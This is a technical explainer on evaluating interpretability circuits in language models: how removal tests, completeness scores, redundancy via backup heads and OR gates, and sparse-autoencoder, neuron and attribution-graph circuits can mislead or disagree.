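Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call their version "kill". With the same ablation and output measure, it equals 1 minus the normalised score above, so a kill of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.2 describe the same result. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a circuit of 11 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. The ideal completeness on that paper's scale is 0, so 0.2 is a fairly good score, though someone used to scores where 1 is best would think the circuit was very incomplete. The larger-is-better scale in the last row comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

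Raw accuracy is easy to misread because chance depends on the task. Yu and colleagues used their search method, DiscoGP, which prunes both weights and edges, to find circuits in GPT-2 small, and then removed those circuits. Accuracy fell to 49.2% on IOI and to 0.31% on factual questions such as the capital of Canada. Both are good results because they are close to what guessing would give, which is 50% on IOI and nearly 0% on open questions.

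Lower accuracy after ablating a circuit also doesn't always mean that the circuit is more complete. On a grammar task with a right and a wrong word form, accuracy fell to 26%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Either the remaining components still carried information about the answer, or the ablation made the model favor one form regardless of the sentence.

"Completeness" has another meaning for methods that divide credit among components. "Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis" also uses the word in this sense, to mean that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

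### Where the tests disagree

The removal test often detects circuits that leave out an alternative route, but it can miss them when the routes depend on a shared component. It can also give a perfect score to a circuit that cannot do the task. The table shows simple models that either succeed (1) or fail (0).

| The full model needs | Proposed circuit | Circuit alone (ideal 1) | Model without circuit (ideal 0) | Largest knockout gap (ideal 0) |
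|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P and Q | P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P, plus either Q or R | P and Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P, plus either Q or R | P, Q and R | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a behaviour requires both P and Q, removing P is enough to destroy it. A circuit containing only P therefore passes the removal test perfectly, even though P cannot produce the behaviour alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues derive the general result that when several inputs are all necessary, a circuit needs to include only one of them to get the best possible removal score.

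The third row is more troubling because the circuit passes both common tests. P and Q reproduce the behaviour, and removing them destroys it, but the circuit omits R, which can replace Q in the model. For example, P might be a head that detects the repeated name, and Q and R might be heads that can each copy the other name to the output. Only knocking out Q alone reveals the omission, because the circuit then fails while the model continues with P and R. The removal test cannot detect a missing route if the circuit includes a component that every route depends on.

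A real circuit can also score well on removal without being sufficient. Yu and colleagues tested an IOI circuit that ACDC had found. Without the circuit, the model chose the right name 50.6% of the time, which is about chance and so a nearly perfect removal score. But the circuit alone also performed at about chance, choosing the right name 51.6% of the time. The circuit's low accuracy may partly reflect the test, since ACDC searches with resample ablation, while Yu and colleagues tested with the equivalent of zero ablation.

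Removing a behaviour also tends to take far fewer components than reproducing it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how four models represent whether something is alive. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced the faithfulness score of the rest of each model to below 0.1, although the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour were often large. *Sparse Feature Circuits* found the same pattern for verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where ablating a few learned features eliminated the model's performance but reproducing most of it took dozens.

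A component can be essential without being specific to the task. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP in GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI. A circuit containing only this MLP would pass the removal test, but it would explain almost nothing about how the model chooses between Mary and John.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues address this with a "net" score. They remove the circuit, measure how much of the target behaviour the model loses, and subtract the average damage to other tasks. A component that most tasks depend on should then score poorly. The net score does not reveal an alternative route like R, because it measures what the removed components affect, not what remains unused in the rest of the model.

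### A circuit for learning from examples

Gao and Gao's study of in-context learning applies several of these ideas. Each prompt lists sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. The output measure is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

Gao and Gao first break the model's answer margin down by component. Components write to the residual stream by addition, so the margin is the sum of their contributions. In Qwen3-4B, the summed contributions matched the model's actual margin with an average error of 0.045. On prompts with twelve examples, the margin was 0.68. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

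Gao and Gao state that this does not test whether the explanation is faithful, let alone complete. The sum includes every component in the model, so it comes out right whichever heads a researcher names as the circuit. It also credits only the component that writes directly to the output. Heads that retrieve the label from the examples get little credit because much of their effect passes through later components.

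The faithfulness test kept the named heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head at the final position, where the model gives its answer. All earlier positions ran normally. The test therefore covers how the model reads information from the examples, but not how it stores that information.

The result depended heavily on the replacement values. Gao and Gao first used each head's average output over ordinary text, and then its output on another prompt from the same set with the same pair of labels. The table gives the margins for arbitrary symbols ("foo" and "bar") and for rare words ("zorp" and "quil"). Each control set contains randomly chosen heads, about as many as the named set above it.

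| Replacement values | Heads kept at the final position | Symbols | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Average over ordinary text | 67 named heads | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| Average over ordinary text | Random heads | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| Average over ordinary text | No heads | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| Matched prompt | 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Matched prompt | Random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
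| Matched prompt | No heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Matched prompt | 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Matched prompt | Random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

With averages over ordinary text as the replacement values, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. Without these controls, a researcher might have concluded that the circuit was wrong. Gao and Gao's explanation is that replacing about a thousand heads with such distant values puts the final position in a state that the late layers have never received as input, so the test no longer distinguishes a good set of heads from a bad one.

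With matched prompts, the named heads clearly beat the controls. Gao and Gao had added 12 heads to the original 67 by this point, but the controls make the comparison fair within each type of replacement. They say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, but the figures in the table work out to 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. Their first version of the matching mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which shifted the results by up to 1 in either direction, more than the whole margin for symbols.

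The set of 189 heads includes 110 that Gao and Gao found later, when they studied meaningful words as labels. This set more than doubles the full model's margin. Removing the other heads in the later layers raises the margin, while removing those in layers 0 to 19 lowers it slightly, by 0.07 for symbols and 0.17 for rare words. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

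Gao and Gao also report a check they call completeness under selection, which tests whether groups of heads chosen on one sample of prompts have the same role on a new sample. Ablating 20 heads that retrieve labels lowered the margin by 0.74 on new prompts, while ablating 20 random heads raised it by 0.02. Ablating 24 heads that suppress the most recent label raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. This is good evidence that the groups have the roles Gao and Gao describe, but it does not test whether other heads have the same roles.

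Neither result meets the 2022 definition of completeness. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete because it loses almost nothing without the remaining heads, but under Wang and colleagues' formula, any difference from the full model counts against completeness, even an improvement. With nothing knocked out, the gap between the circuit and the full model is already 0.89 for symbols and 1.26 for rare words, both larger than the full model's own margin. The heads outside the circuit lower the margin, so an explanation of the model's actual margin would have to include them.

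## Backup components and multiple circuits for one behaviour

The interchangeable routes P and Q in the toy models have counterparts in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found three Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. They then ablated all three at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the Name Movers still ablated, they searched again for heads that directly affect the logits and found that other heads had taken over the copying. They added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as Backup Name Movers.

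A circuit can be faithful without any of the eight Backup Name Movers, as the 13-head baseline is, because the faithfulness test never ablates the Name Movers.

### How backups hide from ablation

The eight backups behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four act much like Name Movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mostly attends to the first mention of the giver and copies that name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses, which on these prompts also means copying the giver. These last four therefore show no preference for the right name until the Name Movers are removed.

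When other components compensate, ablation understates how much a component was doing:

$$\text{measured drop} = \text{the component's contribution} - \text{compensation by others}.$$

If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and other heads add an extra 1.9 when it is ablated, ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.1. A search that keeps components with large measured effects could then discard this head despite its large contribution. Once the head is ablated, its backups look essential. The circuit a search finds therefore depends on what the search has already ablated.

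Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may have produced the backups, though they did not test this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks that still work when parts are missing. Wang and colleagues also note that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study a narrow slice of the training data. For example, two heads that are interchangeable on IOI prompts may do different jobs on other text.

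McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation elsewhere and named it the hydra effect. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, backup heads contribute more when researchers ablate important heads. The same summary describes a somewhat different kind of redundancy, which Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in Llama-2 7B. While this model reasons step by step, several routes write the answer at the same time. Each route collects information from a different part of the text, such as the question, the worked examples or the model's own reasoning.

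The routes in Llama-2 7B are all active in the intact model, whereas a backup does little until something else fails. Ablating one component cannot distinguish the two cases, because the behaviour survives in both.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues describe redundancy with three kinds of gate. In each gate, several senders feed a receiver, which is a component such as a head. An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them.

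They built all three in a tiny transformer with two heads. Let $x$ be the sum of the heads' outputs, where each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated. Then $\max(0, x-1)$ is an AND gate and $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ is an OR gate. The OR gate saturates when one head is active, so the second head adds nothing.

The table shows the receiver's value for a gate with two senders.

| Gate | Both senders normal | One of them noised | Both senders corrupted | One of them denoised |
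|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one sender changes the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, because the other sender is enough to keep the OR gate on. Most search methods use noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. Denoising one sender changes the output of an OR or ADDER gate but not of an AND gate, which still lacks its other input.

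Methods differ in how much of an OR gate they miss. ACDC tests edges in sequence and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. In an OR gate, it removes the first edge it tests because nothing changes, and then has to keep the second. Edge Pruning also keeps one edge, because the circuit needs one to match the model and the penalty on size removes the other. Its initial settings determine which edge it keeps. EAP estimates each edge's effect with all the others in place, so it finds neither. Chen, Yang and colleagues confirmed these predictions in the tiny transformer and found that, under denoising, the methods instead missed parts of AND gates.

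Their main example combines the gates:

$$\text{output} = (A_1 \text{ AND } A_2) + (A_3 \text{ OR } A_4).$$

With all four senders active, the output is 1 + 1 = 2.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone (ideal 2) | Output of the model without it (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing it leaves half the output because A4 still activates the OR gate. The second passes the removal test but produces only half the output because A1 cannot activate the AND gate alone. A search for small, faithful circuits will choose the first circuit over the complete one.

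Replacing A3 with A4 in the first circuit gives another circuit of the same size with the same scores. A model with 20 independent OR gates of this kind would have $2^{20}$, or about a million, equally small and faithful circuits. Two correct runs of a search could then return circuits that differ in many edges.

### Searching with noising and denoising together

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising. Their version of ACDC keeps an edge if the sum of its effects under the two interventions is large enough. Their version of EAP adds the two estimates, and their version of Edge Pruning averages the results of two separate searches.

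Comparing the two circuits can also show which type of gate an edge belongs to. An edge that only noising finds is labelled AND, one that only denoising finds is labelled OR, and one that both find is labelled ADDER. These labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and the method will mislabel them as AND edges.

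They tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels also fit the roles of the heads in the published circuit. Edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles, such as the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads that feed an Induction head. Edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, such as several Induction heads that feed one S-Inhibition head.

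They then compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on IOI, the greater-than task and a grammar task. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, while the denoising circuits were clearly less faithful.

If OR gates cause searches to disagree, the combined method should also give more consistent circuits. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined method reduced this number by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. These reductions are modest, since two circuits of this size can differ on up to 2,000 edges. The comparison does not show how much disagreement remained.

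Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits are no more faithful than existing ones. The number of gates of each type also depends partly on the search method. In the same model, ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges.

The theory also covers only gates that feed the output directly. In the earlier example of a behaviour that needs P and either Q or R, noising Q or R alone changes nothing because the other is still there, and denoising either alone changes nothing because P is still corrupted. Testing one edge at a time with both noising and denoising therefore finds P but misses Q and R. A sequential search such as ACDC may find them, depending on the order in which it tests the edges.

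### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

OR gates predict that a search could find different circuits on purpose. Chen, Jin and colleagues did this with DiscoGP, using only its search over edges. They first found one circuit and then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The second search minimises

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}.$$

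The four terms reward a circuit for performing the task, being small, leaving the rest of the model unable to perform the task, and avoiding the first circuit's edges. The $\lambda$ values weight the last three terms. All edges outside the circuit carry zeros.

| IOI circuit | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
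| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. The researchers repeated the search on Docstring and several grammar tasks. Overlaps ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

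The low overlap applies to edges. Circuits A and B share 64% of the components that appear in either one, but this is not strong evidence of a common mechanism, because each circuit includes about 70% of all components and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93%) in place. B can perform the task perfectly, yet the model without A chooses the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The same thing happens when B is removed, which leaves 92% of A in place. This is puzzling because, if A and B were independent mechanisms, the model should still succeed when either one is removed.

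One explanation is that both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share. The circuits would then resemble P with Q and P with R, with P corresponding to those needed edges. Removing either circuit removes P, so both pass the removal test even though most of the other circuit remains. If so, the number of shared edges is a poor measure of independence, because a few shared edges can matter more than a thousand separate ones.

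Another possible explanation is that B works only in the setting where the search found it, with every other edge carrying zeros. When A is removed from the full model, about 30,000 other edges are still active, and some may work against the right answer. The search also rewarded each circuit for making the rest of the model fail, so it favored edges whose removal disrupts the model, whether or not they carry information about the names. Restoring the 96 shared edges to the model without A would help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the loss of those edges would be the likely cause of the drop.

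### A circuit with three edges

Further results from the same study support the first explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty, producing IOI circuits that averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together the circuits used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all of them. By chance, even three circuits of this size would share less than one edge on average, so 11 edges common to all 20, despite the penalty for sharing, suggest a common core. Chen, Jin and colleagues instead interpret the small intersection as evidence against one.

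Those 11 edges alone were more than 90% accurate. An exhaustive search within them found a circuit of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%:

1. from the input to the first MLP
2. from the first MLP to the values of head 7 in layer 10, which are the information the head copies from the positions it attends to
3. from that head to the output

When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed these three edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they banned all three from the search, it found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. Circuits A and B are both 100% accurate, so each very probably contains at least one of these edges.

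They also removed the edges from the full model, leaving everything else in place.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Edge 1 | 99.9% |
| Edge 2 | 99.9% |
| Edge 3 | 99.8% |
| Edges 2 and 3 | 31.6% |
| Edges 1 and 3 | 31.4% |
| Edges 1 and 2 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. The table supports this, but it also shows that removing two edges out of about 32,500 is enough to make the model fail. A circuit that contains such a pair could therefore pass the removal test whatever its other thousand edges do.

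The pattern is hard to explain. The three edges form a single chain, so cutting any one of them should stop the signal along it, and cutting a second should make no further difference to that signal. The additional damage must come from effects on the rest of the model, and it is unclear what these are. At 31% accuracy, the damaged model also ranks the wrong name higher on most prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so the ablation does more than remove information.

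The head in this circuit is also surprising, because it works against the right answer in the full model. It is head 7 in layer 10, which Wang and colleagues identified as a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. It may produce the right answer alone because the three-edge circuit cuts off everything that determines where the head attends, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score about twice as much as Mary's, leaving Mary with the higher score. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which is not what the head does in the full model. The pruned pronoun circuits succeeded in a similar way, with a head that had lost its attention pattern.

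The three edges are not necessary if the task is narrower. Chen, Jin and colleagues split the IOI prompts by whether the giver or the recipient comes first, banned the three edges and searched again on each half. Both searches found accurate circuits with less than 3.5% of the model's edges, which the researchers see as further evidence that the core is not essential. But when the recipient always comes first, a circuit can succeed by naming the first person in the prompt, without detecting which name is repeated. Success on one half is therefore weak evidence of another way to perform the full task.

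### The influence of the search and the ablation

These circuits may reflect how researchers searched for them. The overlap penalty pushed the search towards unusual circuits, and zero ablation may have let them work in ways the full model does not.

The penalty accounts for part of the low overlap between A and B. Without it, two IOI circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%, more than four times as much as A and B and far above the roughly 1.5% expected by chance. Still, two ordinary runs of the same method produced circuits that were both 100% accurate but differed in most of their edges.

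The choice of ablation also affects how consistent circuits are across runs. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC several times on IOI, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer, which has no significance for the model. With resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges (about half the average) appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 (about 14%) appeared in every run. The loss function also affects consistency. Edge Pruning gave much more consistent circuits when its loss function required them to match the model's whole output.

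The objection therefore applies more to how much circuits differ between runs than to whether they differ. They differ under every method in the study, but an overlap as low as 4% depends on using zero ablation, a loss that rewards only task performance, and a penalty for sharing edges.

A useful control would run the same search on a behaviour the model does not have. Pruning has found a small, accurate circuit for a nonsensical version of the pronoun task in a weight-sparse transformer. If DiscoGP could find circuits of 1,000 edges that reliably chose the wrong name in GPT-2 small, then the accuracy of A and B would be weak evidence of how the model performs IOI.

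### Counting every circuit in a small network

In very small networks, researchers can test every possible circuit, so their results don't depend on a search method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* did this to examine whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the chosen criteria. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

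The study ran every subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

The study also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two algorithms have different intermediate steps. The study looked for groups of neurons that represented the steps of each one, and counted a match only if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a strict causal test supported two incompatible accounts of the same network.

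As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

The raw counts overstate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit usually leaves it perfect, and the study counts both versions. Choosing the smallest circuit still did not single out one explanation. The study also used toy networks. The largest distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The study says the problem might disappear in large language models, but that someone would have to show why.

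Chen, Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why many circuits should also exist in large models. They treat each edge's effect as a list of $D$ numbers, one for each measured output on each prompt, and a circuit's effect as the sum of its edges' lists. Suppose that there are $E$ removable edges, that no edge changes any output by more than $B$, and that differences smaller than $\delta$ don't matter. The number of distinguishable totals for circuits with $s$ edges is then at most

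$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

If the number of possible circuits, $\binom{E}{s}$, is larger than $K$, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. These circuits also give the same answers if the logit of the model's answer is far enough above the others that small differences don't change which is highest.

This argument shows that two circuits agree with each other, but their agreement with the full model must be assumed separately. It also guarantees agreement on only a limited number of outputs, because the number of distinguishable totals grows exponentially with the number of outputs. The proof uses a simplified model with one removable edge per head and MLP, or 156 edges for GPT-2 small. If the largest effect of an edge equals the tolerance $\delta$, the guarantee covers only about 20 outputs, such as the logit difference on 20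 prompts. The argument therefore shows how different circuits can behave alike, but not that GPT-2 small must have several circuits for IOI.

### Many mechanisms or many subgraphs

Chen, Jin and colleagues interpret their circuits as separate mechanisms that are all present and active in the intact model. On this view, A and B are two ways GPT-2 small performs IOI. Alternatively, the model may perform one computation spread over many connections, and each search may find a different subset sufficient to carry it out.

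*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues for the second reading in a different task. Its 75 circuits come from the copying experiment described earlier, which divided words into bands by their frequency in the training data and searched each band separately. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so differences between the circuits could mean either that the model handles rare words differently or that the search is inconsistent.

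In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from repeated searches on the same band overlapped by only 38%. Circuits from different bands overlapped by nearly as much, 37% on average, so the band made little difference.

The study then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band in particular. It started with the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

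$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the edges' own band}}.$$

A transfer efficiency near 100% means that the edges raise accuracy about equally on all bands. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70m. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

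In every model above 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the smaller common core lacked. When the internal state at the final position was swapped between prompts from different bands, the output of these same models followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. This suggests that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words.

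These tests would be uninformative if they always found a single mechanism. To check whether they could detect two, the study trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for the first rule and MLPs for the second. The tests did not find a single mechanism in these models. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, while circuits from repeated searches on one rule overlapped by 79%, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

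However, the circuits for rare and common words are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The study's explanation is that the circuits for rarer words are larger. In a second task, on verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

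The results are good evidence that the copying circuits express one computation, but they don't settle the question for IOI. Copying a repeated sequence is a simple task with a well-known mechanism, and these searches had no penalty for overlap. According to the study, its results are also consistent with several independent pathways in the model, and only ablating multiple circuits could provide specific evidence for them.

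If a model has two independent mechanisms for a task, it should still perform the task when either one is removed, but not when both are. The IOI circuits A and B don't meet the first condition, because removing either one reduces the model to guessing. This favors the second reading, or at least a version of the first reading in which the mechanisms share essential parts. The Name Movers do meet the first condition, since GPT-2 small keeps 95% of its logit difference without them.

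## Coverage scores for feature circuits and attribution graphs

Most of the circuits so far consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, which are large components with many functions. A head that copies "Mary" on IOI prompts may do something different on other text. Newer work often builds circuits from smaller parts, such as single neurons or features that a second network learns from the model's activations. These parts are easier to label, but learned features only approximate the model, so readers need to know how a score treats what the approximation misses.

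### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are the obvious smaller component, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller mention one that responds to the meanings of songs, objects inside other objects, and historical dates. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. *Sparse Transformer* tested this by training an MLP of 1,024 neurons to imitate one with 8,192 neurons, only eight of which are active at a time. Each neuron in the smaller MLP combined the roles of roughly 150 neurons in the larger one.

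A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The list of features $f$ is much longer than $x$, but training penalises nonzero entries, so most are zero on any given token. Each active feature adds its own direction to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the remainder, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the error term.

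A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore replaces the MLP's computation instead of describing its result. Researchers can then trace how one feature affects the next without going through the MLP's own neurons.

### Error terms and early layers in the score

If researchers ran the model on reconstructions alone, small errors would build up from layer to layer. They therefore often add the error term $\varepsilon$ back, which exactly restores the original activation as long as every feature is present. But when they ablate the features outside a circuit, they must decide whether to ablate the error term too. If they keep it, it can carry information about the task that no feature in the circuit represents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* includes error terms in its SAE circuits when their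 estimated effect is large enough, so those circuits can contain parts that nobody can interpret.

Early layers raise a similar problem. A feature that detects the word "politician" may matter in only one sentence of a dataset, so its average effect is small and the search drops it, even though the model needs it to process that sentence. Hanna and Mueller therefore kept all the features in the embeddings and first layer of Pythia-70M, and in the first three layers of Gemma-2-2B.

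These free parts can account for much of a score. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. The free parts alone give 2.4, and adding the circuit's features raises this to 3.2. The circuit then scores 80%, but the free parts alone would score 60%, so the selected features supply only half of the missing 1.6. Readers can work this out only if the paper also reports the score of the free parts alone.

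### Feature circuits for ambiguous sentences

Hanna and Mueller studied sentences that can continue in two ways. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma means that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop or continue with "was". They used 24 sentences of each type and kept every SAE feature whose estimated effect on the choice between continuations exceeded a threshold.

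| Model | Type of sentence | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

None of these circuits scores close to 1, which is a perfect match on the normalised scale. Hanna and Mueller think that the circuit with a score of 3.48 leaves out many features that favour the comma. The circuit with a score of 0.07 recovers almost none of the model's preference, even with three whole layers included by default. Lowering the threshold for Pythia-70M moved the scores towards 1, but slowly and unevenly. Scores close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than a thousand in Gemma-2-2B, too many to label by hand.

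Despite the poor scores, there were useful findings about individual features. Some of Pythia-70M's features detect subjects and others detect objects. Turning the subject detectors up and the object detectors off, and making a similar change to features that mark the ends of clauses, made the model prefer "was" after "signed the bill". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The labelled features therefore influence how the model reads the sentence, but the faithfulness scores show that many unlabelled features do too.

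### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit made of the model's own neurons has no error term because it approximates nothing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons with SAEs were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's output vector, in which a final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

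The paper also replaced integrated gradients, the common method for estimating each neuron's effect, with RelP. Integrated gradients averages gradients at several points between two activations, while RelP needs only one backward pass through a version of the model with linear approximations in place of its nonlinear steps. Together, these changes produced the near-perfect verb-agreement circuits of about 200 neurons described earlier. Describing how the neurons connect took far more detail. A circuit that started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

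Since the nodes are MLP neurons, the test ablates the MLP neurons outside the circuit and leaves the attention heads running. Two hundred neurons can therefore be enough to preserve the model's behavior without explaining how the model carries information from the subject to the verb. The IOI test instead ablated attention heads and left every MLP running.

*Sparse Transformer* made neuron circuits even smaller by changing the model. Its five-layer transformer, trained on children's stories, lets only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at once. The paper's first circuit, the 11 neurons mentioned earlier, predicts "eat" in a story about a hungry boy. Of 15 further circuits, each for a single prompt, 14 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, and those 14 had a median size of 12 neurons.

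The removal scores varied much more. Faithfulness here is the probability the circuit alone assigns to the next word, divided by the probability the full model assigns to it. The removal score is the same ratio after zeroing the circuit, so 0 is ideal. The table shows some of the circuits, each at the size where it first reached a faithfulness of 0.95.

| Prompt | Next word | Neurons | Faithfulness | Removal score |
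|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baby dropped her toy and started to | cry | 15 | 0.989 | 0.009 |
| He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner | table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| The pirate looked at the map to find the hidden | treasure | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| She brushed her hair and looked in the | mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves 90.5% of the word's probability in place. Removing an enlarged circuit of 20 neurons still left 62.5%. The paper attributes such results to redundant pathways. The attention heads and embeddings may also contribute, since they keep running throughout. The formula does not subtract what they predict with every neuron zeroed, so they could account for part of the 0.961 as well.

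### Building an attribution graph

The circuits above are lists of components that researchers test by ablation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead trace how features influence one another on a single prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. The Anthropic researchers applied this method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method has five steps.

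1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the active features at layer $k$, the prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}.$$

2. **Replace the MLPs.** Putting these predictions in place of every MLP output gives the replacement model. Its attention heads work as usual.
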